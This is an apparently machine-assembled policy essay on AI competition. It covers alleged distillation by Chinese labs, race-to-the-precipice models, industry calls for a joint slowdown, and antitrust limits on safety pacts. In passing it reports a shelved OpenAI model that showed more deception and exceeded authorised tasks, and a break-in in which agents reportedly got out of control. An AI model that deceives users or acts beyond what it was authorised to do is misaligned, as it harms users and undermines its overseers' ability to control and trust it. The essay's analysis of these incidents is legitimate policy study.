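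Two details in the advisory need explaining. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after DeepSeek had released both. Later versions of R1 and V3 might account for this. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days, counting the break in June, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used the data late in training, but the agencies' case would be stronger if they showed how much data it collected and when.

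China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the advisory. The commerce ministry has a point about double standards if American officials object to distillation itself. But a company that trains on a Chinese open model usually has its developer's permission, within the limits of the licence, and the commerce ministry's statement does not address the alleged use of intermediaries to evade bans.

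Distillation also affects US chip export controls, because a developer that learns from an American model needs less computing power of its own. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

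### What stopping distillation would do to competition

If much of open models' progress comes from distillation, closed providers that enforced their bans on it better would also face less of the competition that holds down their prices. In the coding example, Opus 5.5 passes 20 more tasks in a hundred than the best open model. That advantage is worth $20 a task to a customer who loses $100 on each failure. If the gap grew to 40 tasks in a hundred, it would be worth $40 a task, and the provider could raise its price accordingly.

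Enforcement could also make AI safer by slowing the spread of dangerous skills to models that nobody can monitor. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on cyberattacks. This may be because closed models refuse to write attacks, so their answers contain few examples to learn from. But developers can also teach models these skills without distillation. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which no American provider's terms can prevent.

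The agencies' advice to American providers could hurt honest customers. The agencies sensibly recommend detecting suspicious accounts, but they also recommend sharing information about those accounts with other providers and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that models trained on them turn out worse. A coding-tool company with heavy, automated traffic could look much like a distiller. If its provider wrongly suspected it, the company would get worse answers without being told, and if several providers shared the suspicion, switching would not help. The advice would also give providers an excuse to quietly degrade a competitor's service.

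Openly refusing service after checking customers' identities would do less damage, because a wrongly refused company would know to appeal or switch to an open model. Amazon and Mistral are not among the accused firms, so their models would remain available even if the crackdown on Chinese developers succeeded. However, Mistral's Large 4 passed fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 5.5 on Amazon's coding test, so many American and European firms would depend on Amazon's Ergo and on the company's willingness to publish a successor.

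## Whether a few rival laboratories can agree to be careful

Z.ai could not have delayed GLM-5.3 for long without losing users, and any laboratory that wants to spend more time on safety has the same problem. If the leading laboratories all took that time together, none would lose customers to the others. But an agreement among competitors to release products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel, and in September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had made such an agreement.

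### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. (Stuart Armstrong is not the economist who modelled two-sided markets.) Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

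A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3. The follower could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and would do so because it prefers an almost 30 per cent chance of success to letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. Its score is then 0.6, which the follower can't beat even with no precautions. The leader wins, and the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent.

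When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. Lower enmity allows more safety because the follower loses less if the leader wins.

If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected lead is 1/(n+1), where n is the number of teams. With an enmity of 1, that is also the expected safety level, so the average chance of a disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same figures. The table applies their formulas to other cases, keeping the enmity at 1. A wider range of capabilities makes skill count for more in the race and cutting corners for less.

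| What each team knows | Range of capabilities | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 0 to 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 0 to 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 to 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 0 to 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 0 to 10 | 9.7% | 21.9% |

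Extra teams usually add danger, but they reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But by their formula, in the case with a wide range of capabilities, the risk stays at zero until there are more than ten teams.

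Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams. With public capabilities between 0 and 1, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 83 to 67 per cent, the same as with only two fiercely opposed teams. If the model is roughly right, laboratories could get much of the safety benefit of a concentrated market by trusting one another more.

The percentages depend heavily on the range of capabilities, which nobody knows, so they are not forecasts. The model also allows only one winner and leaves out customers, courts and second chances. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, so a lone team, with no rival to beat, is perfectly safe.

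### What later models add

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful teams move more slowly and also pay for their precautions. A careless team that works 1.5 times as fast finishes a 100-step race when a careful team has done 67 steps, though it may suffer a disaster along the way and lose its gains. If precautions cost money, even a company without rivals has a reason to skip them, particularly if most of the harm would fall on other people.

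Fear of a catastrophe may not slow rival laboratories down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, the players ignore the risk and race, however large the catastrophe. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of costing every laboratory $100 billion, whoever launches. A laboratory that expects its rival to launch can't avoid that expected $10 billion loss by waiting, so it considers only the prize. This reasoning depends on expecting the rival to launch, and an agreement that both sides could check would change that expectation.

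Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model in which a developer is safe only while it can safely handle a system more capable than any it has built. If it builds a new generation every six months instead of every twelve, its safety researchers have half as long to work on each one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone is safer when rivals don't know each other's capabilities, because a leader that can't see a close follower has less reason to rush. They concede that secrecy can also get in the way of trust. Laboratories could reduce this conflict between secrecy and trust by letting outsiders check their precautions while keeping their next models' capabilities secret.

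*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff from the race. With two teams, public capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is about 0.17, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. All the teams would therefore gain from a pact to take full precautions. But once the others have promised full safety, a team slightly behind the leader can win by breaking its promise a little, so the pact needs some way to catch cheating.

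### When rivalry rewards caution

The opposite argument is that competition can make companies safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors have to match its safety. This works only for precautions that customers can see and value. A dominant company, like Google in search, has less reason to take them.

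OpenAI provided some evidence for this view in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, even though Anthropic and Google were competing hard for the same customers. The company said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

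But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and businesses would soon have noticed. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in in July. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay lasted only weeks. A harder test of a laboratory's caution would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the July break-in had already forced the company to pause its model training. So a laboratory in a close race can pause alone, at least briefly and after something has gone wrong.

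Competition has also worked against caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several well-known safety researchers left OpenAI and other leading laboratories in 2024, citing concerns that release dates were taking priority over safety. OpenAI also quickly signed with the Pentagon when Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use.

These cases suggest that rivalry encourages precautions customers want and discourages those they don't, but there are too few cases to show how large either effect is. A better test would compare how long laboratories test their models when a rival is about to release one with how long they test when no rival is close. The laboratories have those dates, but outsiders would need access to check them.

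### The call to slow down together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers.

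By 2026 the pressure was coming from inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In September Amodei went further and argued that laboratories should start slowing down, because AI was now speeding up AI research and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could get out of control. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

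Amodei proposed three steps. Each laboratory would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, promising evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors hold certain safety conversations. Days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had already been working on safety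 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

The four consumers sued on 18 September, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Such an agreement could have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The plaintiffs have no leaked documents. Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on executives' public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

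The weak point in the complaint is that a court would have to find an agreement, and the public statements don't mention a release date, a limit on computing power or a penalty for going faster. Altman's promise to copy Anthropic's evaluators could be a decision he made alone. The weeks of private talks are harder to judge, because the companies haven't said what they discussed. If the case survives long enough for the consumers to see internal documents, those may show whether the laboratories talked about test results or launch dates.

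### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. A winning plaintiff can collect three times its damages.

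*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) returns to a question Felstead had examined at greater length in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The table draws on both.

| What the laboratories do | Risk under US antitrust law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test one another's models or share reports of accidents | Low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason and see a benefit |
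| Share unreleased models or safety research | Moderate | Rivals might learn release dates or product plans |
| Write common technical standards for safety tests | Usually low | Courts apply the rule of reason to proper standards bodies |
| Pause individually, without any agreement | Low | Section 1 covers only agreements |
| Each agree with the same auditor to pause if any model fails its tests | Serious | One company's failure limits another's output |
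| Sign a contract to pause together | High | A court could treat it as an output limit, illegal per se |
| Pause because a law requires it | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Most of the cooperation that safety researchers want is probably legal already. Laboratories can also work through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research and in March 2025 announced that its members had agreed to share information. It has published little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how quickly members warn one another or how well they avoid discussing business.

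Laboratories could also extend their existing cooperation to unreleased models. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Testing earlier would let each company fix faults before launch, but its competitor would learn what it was about to release. An outside laboratory could limit this disclosure by running both companies' tests and passing on only the dangerous results.

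Joint delay is the hard case. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all investigate, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead points out that the promises, notices, checks and penalties that make such a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement among competitors. A vague understanding would be legally safer but much easier to break.

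Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI laboratories could reply that their products endanger people who never bought them, and that they would pause only after a failed test. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable in such a case, but years of litigation and the risk of triple damages would deter a laboratory even if it expected to win.

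### Waivers, guidance and the official response

US law already gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. If companies notify the government of a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge it by the rule of reason, and a plaintiff can recover only the actual damages instead of triple that amount. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but the law excludes agreements that limit the supply of a product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests adding an exception for pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and some form of review.

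The Law Reform Institute has drafted a different bill, based on a 2015 law protecting companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. It would exempt information and assistance given to reduce the risks of the most advanced models, and let the government seek a court order against abuse. The exemption would cover an urgent warning about a dangerous model, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement to delay that model.

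The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also explain how they would treat safety agreements. Their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000 and withdrawn in December 2024, offered a safety zone to collaborations whose members had no more than 20 per cent of the market. That would not help companies that together receive 95 per cent of business spending on model access. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Even favourable guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers.

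So far, officials have shown little sympathy. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the conversations Amodei wanted to protect. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

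In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published responses from a politically mixed panel of antitrust experts. Most of them also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, including prompt official answers to laboratories that describe a planned agreement and ask whether it would be challenged. One wrote that the best policy would be to regulate AI in advance, since the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. A law requiring a pause after a failed test would also remove most of the antitrust problem.

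An American waiver would not protect the laboratories in Europe, where the same agreement could still be illegal. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers only sustainability.

### When a safety pact becomes a cartel

A joint slowdown would save its members money whether or not safety was their real motive. Suppose three laboratories each spend $30 billion a year on development and produce a new generation of models every six months, at $15 billion a generation. If they agreed to produce one every nine months instead, and each generation still cost $15 billion, each laboratory would save $10 billion a year. Customers would wait longer for better models and could not get them from another provider in the meantime.

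Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects such a commercial motive, noting that spending billions on a race may not be the best sales pitch. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that kept every laboratory in its current position would benefit the leader most.

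None of this proves that the safety concerns are a pretext. Amodei agreed to evaluators who can embarrass his company, which a cartel wouldn't need. But a permission to cooperate has to work even if the companies are not sincere. It could allow a delay only when an outside tester finds a specified danger, end the delay after a fixed period unless the tester renews it, and ban any discussion of prices, customers or launch dates. It could also require members to show that they spent the time and the savings on fixing the danger. An ordinary cartel would gain little from an agreement on those terms.

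The evaluators should not depend on the companies for income or continued access. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders signed to police themselves, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). Her objection applies less to embedded evaluators who can publish without permission, but Anthropic and OpenAI offered that access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

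### Keeping out newcomers

Safety rules can also protect established companies by making it expensive for new ones to compete. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on testing, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a laboratory earning $10 billion and 20 per cent for a start-up earning $50 million. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that generic drug makers can't enter the market. It objects in particular to letting the government block open models that fail safety tests.

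Amodei has answered that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors. In a post that The Code reproduces, he says that SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that he wants to slow only the very best models. He told critics that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). An exemption for small companies removes the cost problem in the start-up example, but it doesn't help a newcomer that has raised enough money to compete at the frontier. That company would face the full rules just when it became a threat to the established laboratories.

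Exempting followers also makes a pact less useful to a cartel. If the leaders are six months ahead and stop for three months while everyone else continues, their lead falls to three months, whereas a pause that binds everyone keeps it at six. So antitrust officials should be more suspicious of a pause that also covers followers.

Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about four months behind on cyber skills, so a long pause by three American companies would let developers outside the pact reach the same capabilities, possibly with weaker safeguards. Officials could limit that problem by applying the same danger test to any model that reaches the frontier, whoever made it, and leaving weaker models alone. They would still need a way to test Chinese models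 before release, which an agreement among American laboratories cannot provide.
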